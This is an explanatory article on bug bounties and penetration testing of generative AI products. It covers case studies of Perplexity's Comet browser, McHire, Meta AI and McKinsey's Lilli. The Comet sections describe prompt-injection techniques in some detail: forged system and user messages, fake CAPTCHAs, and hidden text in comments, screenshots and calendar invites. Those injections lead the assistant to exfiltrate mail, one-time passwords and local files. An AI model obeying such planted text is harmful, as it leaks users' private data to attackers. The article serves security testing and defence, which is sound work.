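# Bug bounties and outside penetration tests for generative AI applications

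## Bug bounties, penetration tests and what generative AI changes

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its products. In a penetration test, a hired outside firm attacks a system for a limited time and within an agreed scope. Both come from conventional software security, where the browser maker Netscape pioneered the bounty in 1995. Companies now apply both to generative AI applications, products that put a generative model behind an interface, usually with access to data, tools or accounts. A customer-service chatbot is a simple case. An assistant that reads someone's email and sends replies is more exposed, because it holds private data and can act on it.

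Bug bounties and penetration tests carry over only in part to generative AI. They still work on the ordinary software that makes up much of an AI product. The model is harder to test because nobody can fully specify what it should do, so it is difficult to report a given behavior as a bug.

### Four ways to look for flaws

The first people to attack a new product usually work for the company that built it. An internal red team is a group of a developer's own staff who attack its products to find flaws. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) observed that such teams in AI then existed mostly within large industry and government labs. In a penetration test, outsiders attack the system under contract. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the test as "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" by trying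 to breach that system with an adversary's tools.

Two other arrangements are open to people the company has never met. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives them a channel and rules for reporting flaws, without payment. A bug bounty also pays them for flaws they report. Both normally include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Like a penetration test, both have a scope that defines which systems, flaw types and methods they cover.

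| | Who tests | Access | How long | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Employees | Source code, design documents, unreleased builds | Continuously | Employment; the salary does not depend on findings |
| Penetration test | A hired firm | Whatever the contract grants, from the public interface to source code | Usually days or weeks | The contract; the fee does not depend on findings |
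| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Anyone | Usually the public product | Open-ended | Nothing; public thanks at most |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or researchers by invitation | Usually the public product | Open-ended, or a contest with a deadline | A valid report, in scope, that nobody filed earlier |

Of the differences in the table, payment probably shapes behaviour most. A penetration testing firm collects its fee even if it finds nothing, so the client can ask it to test the less interesting parts of a system and record what it tried. A bounty hunter earns nothing without finding a flaw, and generally nothing for a flaw someone else found first. Timing also differs. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Penetration testing* requires a test before the first release, at least one a year, and another after any significant architectural change. It isn't obvious whether a new model behind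 an unchanged interface counts as such a change.

### The life of a report

Bug bounty programmes have strict requirements for researchers' reports. In 2024, Microsoft paid for reports of flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant, only if the company did not already know of the flaw, the flaw was rated "Critical" or "Important" in severity, and the report gave clear steps to reproduce it on the latest version.

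The next step is triage, which means checking, ranking and routing the reports. Many are duplicates. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) counted 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 3,905 of them duplicated an earlier report. The recent rise in AI-written reports also adds to the work of triage. When the product contains a model, the triager needs details that a website flaw would not require. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, and developers told them they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location. Most of the forms had a field for the model's name but left the other details to free text or omitted them.

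The severity rating usually determines the payment. A triager compares the flaw with a published scale, which Microsoft calls a bug bar. In Microsoft's *Security bug bar sample*, a flaw that lets someone bypass a security feature such as a firewall starts at "Important", and the triager can adjust the rating.

Engineers then fix the flaw. Atefi and colleagues found a mean of 81 days between first report and fix for flaws in Chromium's stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, and 12 days for flaws that affected only development versions. After the fix, somebody, ideally the original finder, repeats the attack to check that it now fails. Publication comes last. Some programmes let researchers publish after a set delay, others want to agree the text and date, and others forbid publication. At this point, a flaw in conventional software often receives a CVE, a public identifier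 that lets everyone who runs the software look it up.

Outside testing is a second layer that looks for flaws remaining after the developer's own safeguards and internal testing, but it does not itself stop an attack. NCSC compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's, which can find a problem but does not treat it. Until the developer ships a fix, the flaw stays in the product, where other people can find it. In Chromium's stable releases, 8.6% of the flaws were reported again by at least one other person, and that figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw but did not report it. A company that cannot fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from a bounty. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a nonprofit that works on harms from algorithms, argues that organisations need "digestive systems" to respond to the reports they invite.

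### Why outsiders find different flaws

Paying outsiders makes more sense than hiring more staff if they find flaws that staff would not soon have found themselves. There are reasons to expect that they will. A crowd has a wider range of skills than any one team, and outsiders don't share the builders' assumptions about how people will use the product. Rewards encourage them to look for severe flaws. They also attack the product as deployed, with its real settings and accounts, while staff often work on a test build.

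Atefi and colleagues checked whether the difference shows up in practice. They sorted 14 years of Chromium reports and about a decade of reports for Firefox, Mozilla's browser, by whether the reporter worked for the vendor. The two groups' reports differed significantly on everything the researchers measured: release version, severity, type of weakness, affected component and programming language. In Chromium, 78.9% of outside reports concerned stable releases, against 50.1% of internal ones. Chromium's own staff most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allotted area, whereas outsiders most often reported code that kept using memory the program had already released. In Firefox, though, both groups most often reported access outside the allotted area.

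The figures best support the point about deployed products. They can't separate the effect of skills from that of incentives or fresh assumptions, and with thousands of reports even modest differences will be statistically significant. It is also unclear whether bounty hunters find the flaws that criminals would. The researchers could identify only 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited, all of them in stable releases. This small sample suggests that outsiders' choice of targets is closer to attackers' than the staff's is, but still not very close. Of the exploited flaws, 71.4% were of high severity, compared with 45.3% of outside reports. Browsers are also conventional software with conventional patches, so applying the result to AI products is a guess, though a reasonable one.

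### The three layers of an AI product

YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* (2026) usefully divides an AI product into three parts. YesWeHack sells bug bounty services, but the division does not depend on its sales pitch. The first part is ordinary software, such as login pages, databases and the code that decides who may see which file. The second is the connections through which the model reads data and operates tools. The third is the model's own behaviour, meaning what it will and won't say.

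Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack works because a language model takes in its developer's instructions, its user's request and any retrieved document as one run of text, with no dependable way to tell which parts to obey. YesWeHack describes a case from its own programmes in which poisoned documents caused a model to expose other users' data.

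A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce output its developer forbids. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the two can be worded alike. But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim of someone else's text in an indirect prompt injection.

*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Validated reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 210%, and prompt injection findings rose 540%. These percentages don't show how many reports there were to begin with, and that number may have been low.

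### What counts as a bug

Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2024) that any bug bounty first needs "a really clear definition of what we mean by bugs". This is mostly achievable for ordinary software, because a program has an intended behaviour and a researcher can demonstrate a departure from it that anyone can reproduce.

A model's intended behaviour is much vaguer. tianpan.co gives the example of a feature whose whole specification is to respond helpfully. A researcher who gets an unhelpful answer may have found a bug, or something the model has always done that nobody had noticed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI security risks, listed this as the specification problem: people often cannot state an AI system's desired properties in advance, which makes them hard to verify.

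Some researchers respond by widening the definition. Longpre and colleagues use the word "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies extends the term to harm without an attacker. *To Err is AI* (2024) mentions two such incidents, in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had made up. False citations don't obviously fit a conventional bounty. The paper documents a trial at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the organisers applied the customs of vulnerability reporting to this wider class of failures.

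The same input may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Ordinary software has intermittent faults too, typically when the timing of two operations conflicts, but an engineer can usually trace them to particular lines of code. With a model, "reproducible" has to mean succeeding at a certain rate, and someone must decide what rate is high enough to pay for.

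A flaw in a generative AI application often can't be patched, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, add a classifier that blocks suspicious exchanges, or remove some of the product's permissions. More training or a classifier may only make the attack succeed less often, and may also block innocent requests. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI systems, which is still a fair question. Without an answer, a triager can't tell when to close a report.

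### Three reports about one email assistant

Imagine an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises it and can send replies. Its maker runs a conventional bounty and receives three reports.

One report concerns the web application around the assistant and is handled as it would be for a product without a model. A logged-in customer can open another customer's saved drafts because the server never checks who owns them. The triager reproduces this on the first try and rates it by the sensitivity of the exposed data. Microsoft's scale for online services likewise pairs classes of data with types of vulnerability. Engineers add the missing check, the attack fails on retest, and the researcher receives the reward.

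Another report concerns the link between the model and the mailbox. A stranger sends an email containing text that the assistant mistakes for an instruction. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards private messages to the stranger. This works six times in ten. The programme already has a term for moving private data to a place the attacker controls, data exfiltration, but its procedure is less suited to an attack that works only some of the time. A triager who tries it once has a four-in-ten chance of seeing nothing and closing the report. Severity depends on what the assistant can do. If it could only summarise, the same email might cause no more than a strange summary. For this reason, YesWeHack argues for rating such reports by the whole chain of events. The best fix may be to require the user's approval before any message goes to a new address, without changing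 the model. If the maker retrains the model instead, the retest has to cover many rewordings, since one failed attack proves little. Microsoft keeps a separate severity scale for AI flaws, and its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) added the online-services scale alongside it for consumer Copilot products.

The remaining report is of a jailbreak, in which a user has found a wording that gets the assistant to write an abusive letter, which the maker's rules forbid. Nobody has entered another person's account and no data has moved, so a conventional programme closes the report as out of scope. Microsoft's classification for AI systems also separates security vulnerabilities from harmful generated content. Excluding the report seems right for an abusive letter, which the user could have written unaided. It seems much less right for a universal jailbreak, one technique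 that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests, if some of those requests concern weapons. The title of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, summarises the case for excluding misuse.

### Early proposals and Twitter's contest

Proposals to pay people for finding flaws in AI predate today's chatbots. In February 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* included a section on "AI-Specific Exploit Bounties" and asked whether governments or philanthropists might pay where vendors would not. That May, Elazari Bar On proposed bounties for biased algorithms in *We need bug bounties for bad algorithms*. By 2020 AI researchers were recommending pilot bounties for bias and safety, and noting that a company might sensibly pay for a flaw it could not yet fix, because users benefit from accurate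 documentation. Twitter was the first to try one, after users complained in 2020 that its image-cropping model treated people unequally. In its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), it gave entrants the model and its code for one week, under rules that kept the contest separate from its security bounty. The winning entry showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the hardest part was writing a grading rubric concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to admit unexpected harms, which is again the problem of defining a bug. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had opened only a relatively unimportant algorithm and offered just $7,000 in total to five winners.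 The rubric also gave more points for harms that affected more people, which, as the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) complained, discouraged the search for biases against small groups. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for successors in late 2024 and found four other programmes, all of them time-limited contests run by US organisations, with no published prize pool above $24,000.

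## Perplexity's Comet browser: a penetration test before launch and reports after it

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. An assistant in its sidebar can read pages, search the browsing history and click through websites as the user would. It can also open Gmail if the user has logged in. Before launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack these features, which it did in April 2025. Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026. By then, other outsiders had several times reported much the same weakness as the one it describes.

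### The audit

Trail of Bits began with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could reach it. It divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which holds browser profiles, browsing data and login cookies, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools carry data between the zones when they fetch content from web addresses, control the browser and search the history. A tool that opens pages with the user's cookies can bring private mail into the assistant's session, and another that can visit any address can then send the mail out as part of the address.

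The testers then built their own web pages and assumed that a user would ask the assistant to summarise one. Four classes of prompt injection worked. Some pages included text saying that a proper summary required extra steps. Others imitated a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA. The other two classes were fake system instructions and fake user requests, which looked like messages from the product's developer and the user respectively. The testers often combined these techniques. In one exploit, they forged a user message granting permission to share personal data, then used that permission in a second page.

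In all five published exploits, the user asked for a page summary and the contents of their Gmail went to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits writes that the assistant "often" acted on the forged messages but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how reliably the attacks worked.

One exploit contained a fake warning in which the testers had accidentally misspelled three words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the typos, but without a count of runs, the difference could be due to chance. Either way, an engineer who copies an attack into a bug tracker may well correct the spelling, find that the attack fails and close a flaw that is still there. A retest therefore needs the exact original text as well as reworded versions.

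The firm based its recommendations on the data paths it had mapped. It advised developers to treat system instructions, user requests and outside content as separate levels of trust, and to give the assistant only the permissions its job requires. It also recommended keeping a library of injection techniques and testing the product against them regularly. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said in the same post that the firm's approach "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch".

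### Reports after launch

Comet launched on 9 July 2025 for subscribers who paid $200 a month, and Perplexity made it free worldwide on 2 October, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The browser company Brave sent Perplexity the first of the reports below sixteen days after launch. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack that began with hidden text in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password for their Perplexity account and read the password in Gmail. It then posted the address and password in a reply to the comment, which let the attacker take over the account.

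More reports of attacks on Comet's assistant followed. LayerX, which sells a tool that scans websites for malicious links, built a link that, when clicked, made the assistant send out mail and calendar data. LayerX also tried a page that presented the theft of data as part of a game. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes hidden text, on a web page or in a Google Doc, that made the assistant display a fake upgrade notice linking to a phishing page. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes instructions hidden in text too faint for a person to notice when taking a screenshot.

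Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack delivered through a calendar invitation. When a user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* covers a related attack, in which the assistant entered the user's 1Password vault and exposed stored passwords.

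The remaining report, sudi's *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron found a cross-site scripting flaw on a Perplexity subdomain. This ordinary website flaw lets an attacker run code within someone else's site. Comet's built-in extension accepted commands from every Perplexity subdomain, so an attacker could use the flaw to make the assistant open and read any page.

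| Reported | Finder | Perplexity's first response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | Initial fix after two days | Incomplete on retest; apparently patched by 13 August; still open in further tests after 20 August |
| 27 August 2025 | LayerX | "Not Applicable" | LayerX published in October and mentioned no fix |
| 16 September 2025 | ActiveFence | "Non-applicable" | Perplexity raised the severity on 9 October |
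| 1 October 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | None in the published timeline | Brave published on 21 October |
| 20 October 2025 | LayerX | "Closed / ignored", in LayerX's words | Same status when LayerX published in 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs | Rated critical | First patch failed; Zenity confirmed the second on 13 February 2026 |
| No date given | sudi | Patch within 24 hours | Hacktron confirmed the fix; Perplexity paid $6,000 |

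Most of those who reported flaws in Comet had a commercial interest in doing so. Brave was building a competing assistant, and the others sell security products or services. Their published demonstrations make the findings hard to dismiss, but their descriptions of severity warrant more caution.

Three of the fixes have published retests by the people who found the flaws, and only the fix for Hacktron's web flaw held the first time. Perplexity first addressed the calendar flaw by changing the browser's code to block the assistant's access to local files, so the protection no longer depended on the model recognising an attack. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* reports that Zenity found a way around the block on 27 January 2026, using a different form of file address, and that Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February. The whole process took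 114 days, although Perplexity had rated the flaw critical. The bypass was still a conventional bug with a conventional patch. The Decoder notes that the researchers praised the code-level block, but that some other protections, including the one for the password vault, required users to change their settings.

Perplexity and its critics also disagreed about what counted as a vulnerability. LayerX reports that Perplexity could not identify any security impact from LayerX's link attack. Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* gives a different reason, that Perplexity considered the weakness beyond its control to fix, which could be true even of a serious flaw. Perplexity rejected ActiveFence's report at first and changed its mind three days after ActiveFence published. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity helped change its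 mind.

Perplexity objected more specifically in a dispute with the security firm SquareX, which said that an interface in one of Comet's extensions would expose users' devices to anyone who broke into Perplexity's site. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity called this "entirely false", saying the attack needed developer mode and a human to carry out the steps. The companies also disagreed about the disclosure. TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* reports that Perplexity received a link to a document it could not open, while SquareX claimed that Perplexity had quietly updated Comet afterwards. If developer mode was necessary, the flaw threatened fewer users than SquareX claimed. But Hacktron's finding shows that a break-in on a Perplexity site was a realistic starting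 point for an attack.

### New flaws or an old one left open

Perplexity's public account of its fixes changed over these months. Its head of communications said that the flaw from Brave's first report "is fixed" and credited the company's "pretty robust bounty program", as PPC Land reported. On 22 October 2025 Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". Both statements could be true if the first referred to one exploit and the second to prompt injection in general. But by then Chaikin and Sahib had updated their report to say that further tests showed Perplexity had not fully mitigated that kind of attack.

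The same distinction helps explain the audit. In April a web page could make the assistant fetch private mail and send it to an attacker. In July a Reddit comment could make it fetch a one-time password from the same mailbox and publish it. This could have been a regression, in which a fixed flaw returns, and outsiders can't rule that out because Trail of Bits published no retest results. A simpler explanation is that Perplexity fixed the particular exploits but not the underlying class of flaw. Chaikin and Sahib likewise trace the attacks they found to a single cause, the browsers' failure to keep the user's input separate from web content.

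Hacktron's web flaw is the clearest new one. The crafted link and the calendar invitation are harder to classify because each used a new route or stole a new kind of data but had a known cause. A bounty programme that pays per route has reason to call them new, while an engineer who counts causes would see the same problem again and would probably fix it by restricting what the assistant can do after reading untrusted text.

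It may not be possible to eliminate prompt injection. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, calls it "a fundamental property of current LLM technology". If so, a penetration test can't certify that an assistant is free of the flaw, but it can still measure how much effort an attack takes and how much damage follows.

Perplexity has since published its own measurements, though not of Comet. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Perplexity and two American universities, collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, so such attacks also occur outside researchers' demonstrations. They built 32,187 test cases from these injections. They also trained a small detector that wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages, depending on the input format, while GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged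 about a fifth.

A model that can detect an attack may not resist it. Chen and colleagues ran fifteen models first as detectors and then as assistants on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the model had flagged that injection in the detection test.

Outsiders still know little about how Perplexity tests the browser as a whole. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, found that Perplexity had not documented its safety evaluation methods or results for Comet.

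### Scoping a penetration test of an AI product

The scope of a penetration test for a conventional website is largely a list of addresses, accounts and dates. Scoping a test of an AI product involves several more decisions, and the Comet reports show what can go wrong with each.

A threat model should name the attacker, the goal and every channel through which outside text reaches the model. The exploits that Trail of Bits published all start with a user asking for a summary of a web page. Other people later found attacks that used links, documents, screenshots and calendar invitations. A test limited to web pages could miss all of these, even if the underlying cause were the same. A starting point for deciding what to test is the 2025 list of top ten risks for applications built on language models from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. It puts prompt injection first and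 includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs. The client and the testers still have to agree how many attempts are enough.

The company must also decide how much access to give testers. ActiveFence tested Comet without access to its internals. Its injections failed at first, then began to work after it reached the limit on free requests. ActiveFence suggested that Comet might have switched to a smaller model, or that memory or caching had affected the answers, but it could not check. Logs of the model version and each tool call would probably have shown the cause. Testers should usually also receive the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Zenity Labs extracted Comet's system prompt and imitated its internal format, so withholding the prompt from a paid tester mostly wastes the tester's time. Source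 code helps with testing the ordinary software. Hacktron's researchers found a way to reach the assistant by reading the extension's code.

Test accounts keep real people's data out of the exercise. Zenity Labs used two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The victim's mailbox should contain invented messages with unique marker strings, so that testers can recognise even fragments of stolen text. ActiveFence's experience is a reason to have an account for each subscription tier and to test each one within and beyond its request limit.

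If an attack works with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it fails on all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester will miss an attack that works one time in ten about 35% of the time with ten runs, and about 4% of the time with thirty. If all *n* runs fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 10% after thirty runs and 1% after three hundred. People who run bug bounties face a version of this problem when they decide how reliably an attack must work to earn a reward.

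The formula assumes that every run happens under the same conditions, so each run should start in a fresh conversation with the same model and settings. It also covers only repeated runs of one text, whereas an attacker can rewrite the text after each failure. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 1,024 tasks with assistants built on seven models. Unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total, it succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against the most resistant model and 95.41% against the least. These percentages count tasks on which any attempt succeeded, so they don't give a success rate for any single text. But a tester who only replayed known injections would have found all seven models nearly safe. A scope should therefore set separate budgets for revising and repeating attacks.

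The results also varied with the attacker's goal. The most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker wanted to change its answer, but on only 7.90% where the attacker wanted it to change something in an application. Testers should report each goal separately, because a single overall rate would not show this difference.

Many AI products run on another company's model, so testing them sends hostile text to that company's servers. If the supplier's terms forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, the client cannot authorise the test alone. The supplier might suspend the account during the test, which would also cut off customers if their service uses the same account. The client should get written permission that names the accounts, dates and types of attack. The same applies to any other outside service the testers will touch, such as a mail provider.

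Pass criteria should describe consequences rather than the model's words. In one version of Zenity's attack, Comet displayed a warning after it had already sent the data, so a test that only required a warning would have counted this as a success. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable when an agent has access to email, banking or corporate software. No practical number of trials can show that a model never fails, which is a reason to add protections that don't depend on the model, such as a block in the code or a required approval from the user. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that an assistant always ask for confirmation just before it sends an email.

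The criteria should also cover ordinary use, because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test that counted only successful attacks. ActiveFence complained that Comet sometimes detected hidden instructions and refused to summarise the page at all, although the refusal did protect the user's data.

The original contract should include a retest, because a client who has to buy one separately may not bother. Chaikin and Sahib found within a day that the first fix was incomplete. They passed a later version, but after publication they found that the attack was still possible. The saved attacks should also be run again whenever the product switches to a new model, even if nothing else changes.

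### A scope statement for a mail and web assistant

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example can now also browse the web and runs on another company's model. A short scope statement might read as follows.

1. The test covers the release version of the assistant, its web application, its browser extension and its connection to the mailbox. It covers the supplier's model only as this product uses it.
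2. The attacker can send the user an email, a calendar invitation, a document or a link, and can publish web pages. The attacker has no access to the user's account or device. The goals are to obtain private mail, to send a message as the user and to change account settings.
3. The testers receive the source code, the system prompt, and logs of model versions and tool calls.
4. The client provides one attacker account and two victim accounts for each subscription tier. The victims' mailboxes contain only invented messages with marker strings.
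5. For each pairing of channel and goal, the testers may revise an attack up to 50 times. They then run the most promising version 30 times, each in a fresh conversation, and record every result.
6. Testing starts after the model's supplier and the mail provider have given written permission.
7. The product fails if marked text reaches the testers' server in any run, or if the assistant sends a message or changes a setting without the user's approval. A warning after the event does not count as protection. The assistant must also complete at least 95 of 100 ordinary tasks on pages without attacks.
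8. After the fixes, the testers replay each successful attack 300 times, exactly as saved, and spend two days on new variants. The client repeats the replay at every change of model.

The numbers are judgement calls. Three hundred clean replays would put the success rate of that exact text below about 1%. That rate may still be too high for an assistant that opens thousands of emails a day, and the replays may be too expensive for a small company. The pass criterion also gives the client a reason to want fewer trials, since each one is another chance to fail. Both sides should therefore agree on the numbers before testing begins, and the report should state them next to the result.

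## Ordinary web flaws in AI products: McDonald's, Meta AI and McKinsey

Hacktron reached Comet's assistant through an ordinary website flaw. In three other cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders reported ways to reach private data in AI products without manipulating a model. They found a guessable password, servers that didn't check who owned a record, and a database that could run a stranger's commands. The cases attracted attention partly because the companies are famous, so they can't show what share of flaws in AI products are of this kind. But these kinds of flaws existed before chatbots, and a conventional penetration test or bounty can find them.

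### McDonald's: an old password and a record number

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website run by the hiring-software company Paradox.ai. Its chatbot, Olivia, asks applicants for their contact details and available shifts, then gives them a personality test. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system in a few hours in mid-2025.

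Carroll and Curry started with the chatbot, Olivia, after seeing complaints on Reddit about its nonsensical answers. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to pick from a list of preset replies. If so, Olivia is barely generative AI, though the systems behind any chatbot could have the same flaws. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners. The page directed users to McDonald's single sign-on, the company's central login, but it also had a small link for Paradox's own staff. They entered "123456" as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.

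The test restaurant's staff were all Paradox employees, so the login alone exposed no real applicants. To see how the system worked, Carroll and Curry applied for one of its test jobs and opened their own application from the restaurant's side. Their browser requested the record by its number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, McHire's server returned a real applicant's name, contact details and form answers, along with a token that would let someone log in as that applicant and read the original chat. This fault is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a server returns whatever record is requested without checking that the requester is allowed to see it. The imaginary email assistant had the same fault, which let one customer open another's saved drafts.

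Carroll and Curry put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. They don't explain how they counted, but the figure matches their record number. According to Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), the two researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained candidates' personal information. Paradox also said that most of the records in the system did not belong to any candidate. That would mean fewer than half of the 64 million were exposed applicants, but Paradox gave no figure.

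Paradox also said that nobody except the researchers had used the test account since 2019, but this does not rule out access through other accounts, such as a restaurant manager's. Carroll and Curry write in their post on ian.sh that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved the same records. Paradox did not say whether it had checked other accounts for such requests.

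Carroll and Curry had trouble reporting the flaws. They found no public contact for security reports, and Paradox's security page offered only an assurance that visitors needn't worry about security, so they emailed people more or less at random. Once they reached the right people, the companies responded quickly. McDonald's replied 38 minutes after the first report, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems. Paradox then promised a bug bounty and an easy way to contact its security team. Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* later reported that Paradox had announced no such initiatives, although its update did include a contact address.

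Paradox had already paid for penetration tests but admitted that none found the problem. It did not publish their scope. The testers may never have tried the staff login, or they may have lacked an account they could use to request records. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When asked how this was possible, Paradox replied that it had not then held its contractors to its internal standards.

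A red team that tested only Olivia's replies would probably have found as little as Carroll and Curry did at first. The valuable part of the product was the store of applications from restaurants across the chain, and applicants never see the page that leads to it. A plain web form would have collected much of the same information, though not the conversation transcripts, so the chatbot was only partly responsible for concentrating it.

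### Meta AI: other people's prompts

Meta AI, Meta's chatbot and image generator, had a similar fault. Sandeep Hodkasia, who founded the security firm AppSecure, found it while studying how the product lets users edit their generated images. He explains in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) that the user's browser sent an edit request identifying a set of images by number. Meta's server checked that the requester had logged in but not that the images belonged to them. If an attacker substituted the number of another user's images, the server returned that user's prompt and the generated image.

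Sandeep writes that an attacker could find a number in a shared link or guess one, because the format was predictable. Guessing threatens people who have shared nothing, whereas someone who shares a link has already chosen to show the image, though perhaps not the prompt. He doesn't say how many guesses an attacker would need, so readers can't estimate from his account how many users were at risk. Meta accepted that the flaw could have exposed private media but told Sandeep that it had found no evidence of abuse.

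Meta paid Sandeep $10,000, more than the entire prize pool of Twitter's bias contest. Its existing bounty could handle the report easily because Meta doesn't intend one user to read another's prompts, so nobody had to debate whether the behaviour was a bug. A tester can also prove the flaw with two accounts of their own, without opening a stranger's data. Sandeep reported it on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix after 29 days and the full fix after 119, which is longer than the average for flaws in Chromium's stable releases. Sandeep doesn't explain the delay.

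This old fault exposed more in Meta AI because the product stored each prompt with its image so that the user could return and edit it. A prompt can reveal more than the picture does, and Sandeep mentions personal scenarios and sexual content. A red team trying to make the image generator produce forbidden pictures would have no reason to put another user's number into an edit request, so it would see only its own images. It is unclear from Meta's message to Sandeep whether the company's own testers had examined the editing feature.

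### McKinsey: what CodeWall claimed and what McKinsey confirmed

The consultancy McKinsey built Lilli, an AI platform, for its staff, who use it to query decades of internal research and to work on client projects. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that over 70% of the firm uses Lilli, sending more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall is a security startup whose founder, Paul Price, is its only employee. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's automated attack agent found a way into Lilli's database without a login.

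According to CodeWall, the agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where a server accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. Programs often send a database instructions written in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a program pastes an outsider's text into an instruction, and the database carries out that text too. Prompt injection has a similar cause, but programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the data separately, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

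Lilli's developers had apparently done this for the values in each request but not for the field names that label them. Error messages repeated those names, which revealed the mistake, and CodeWall reports that its agent was receiving live data after fifteen more attempts. CodeWall also reports that OWASP ZAP, a widely used scanner, missed the flaw when it ran the tool, which is plausible because scanners usually focus on values.

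McKinsey (2026) responded with a short statement on 11 March, two days after CodeWall published its account. The two companies' accounts overlap less than much of the coverage suggested.

| | CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's position |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Database injection without a login, with read and write access | Confirmed "a vulnerability" but not its type |
| Conversations | 46.5 million messages accessible | Confirmed no number; found no evidence that anyone accessed client data |
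| Files | 728,000 files, with sensitive names | Not in the statement; a person close to McKinsey said the files themselves were "never at risk" |
| Accounts and research | 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from internal documents | Not in the statement |
| Instructions to the model | 95 configurations, in a database the agent could write to | Not in the statement |
| The fix | All 22 endpoints closed by 2 March | Fixed within hours |

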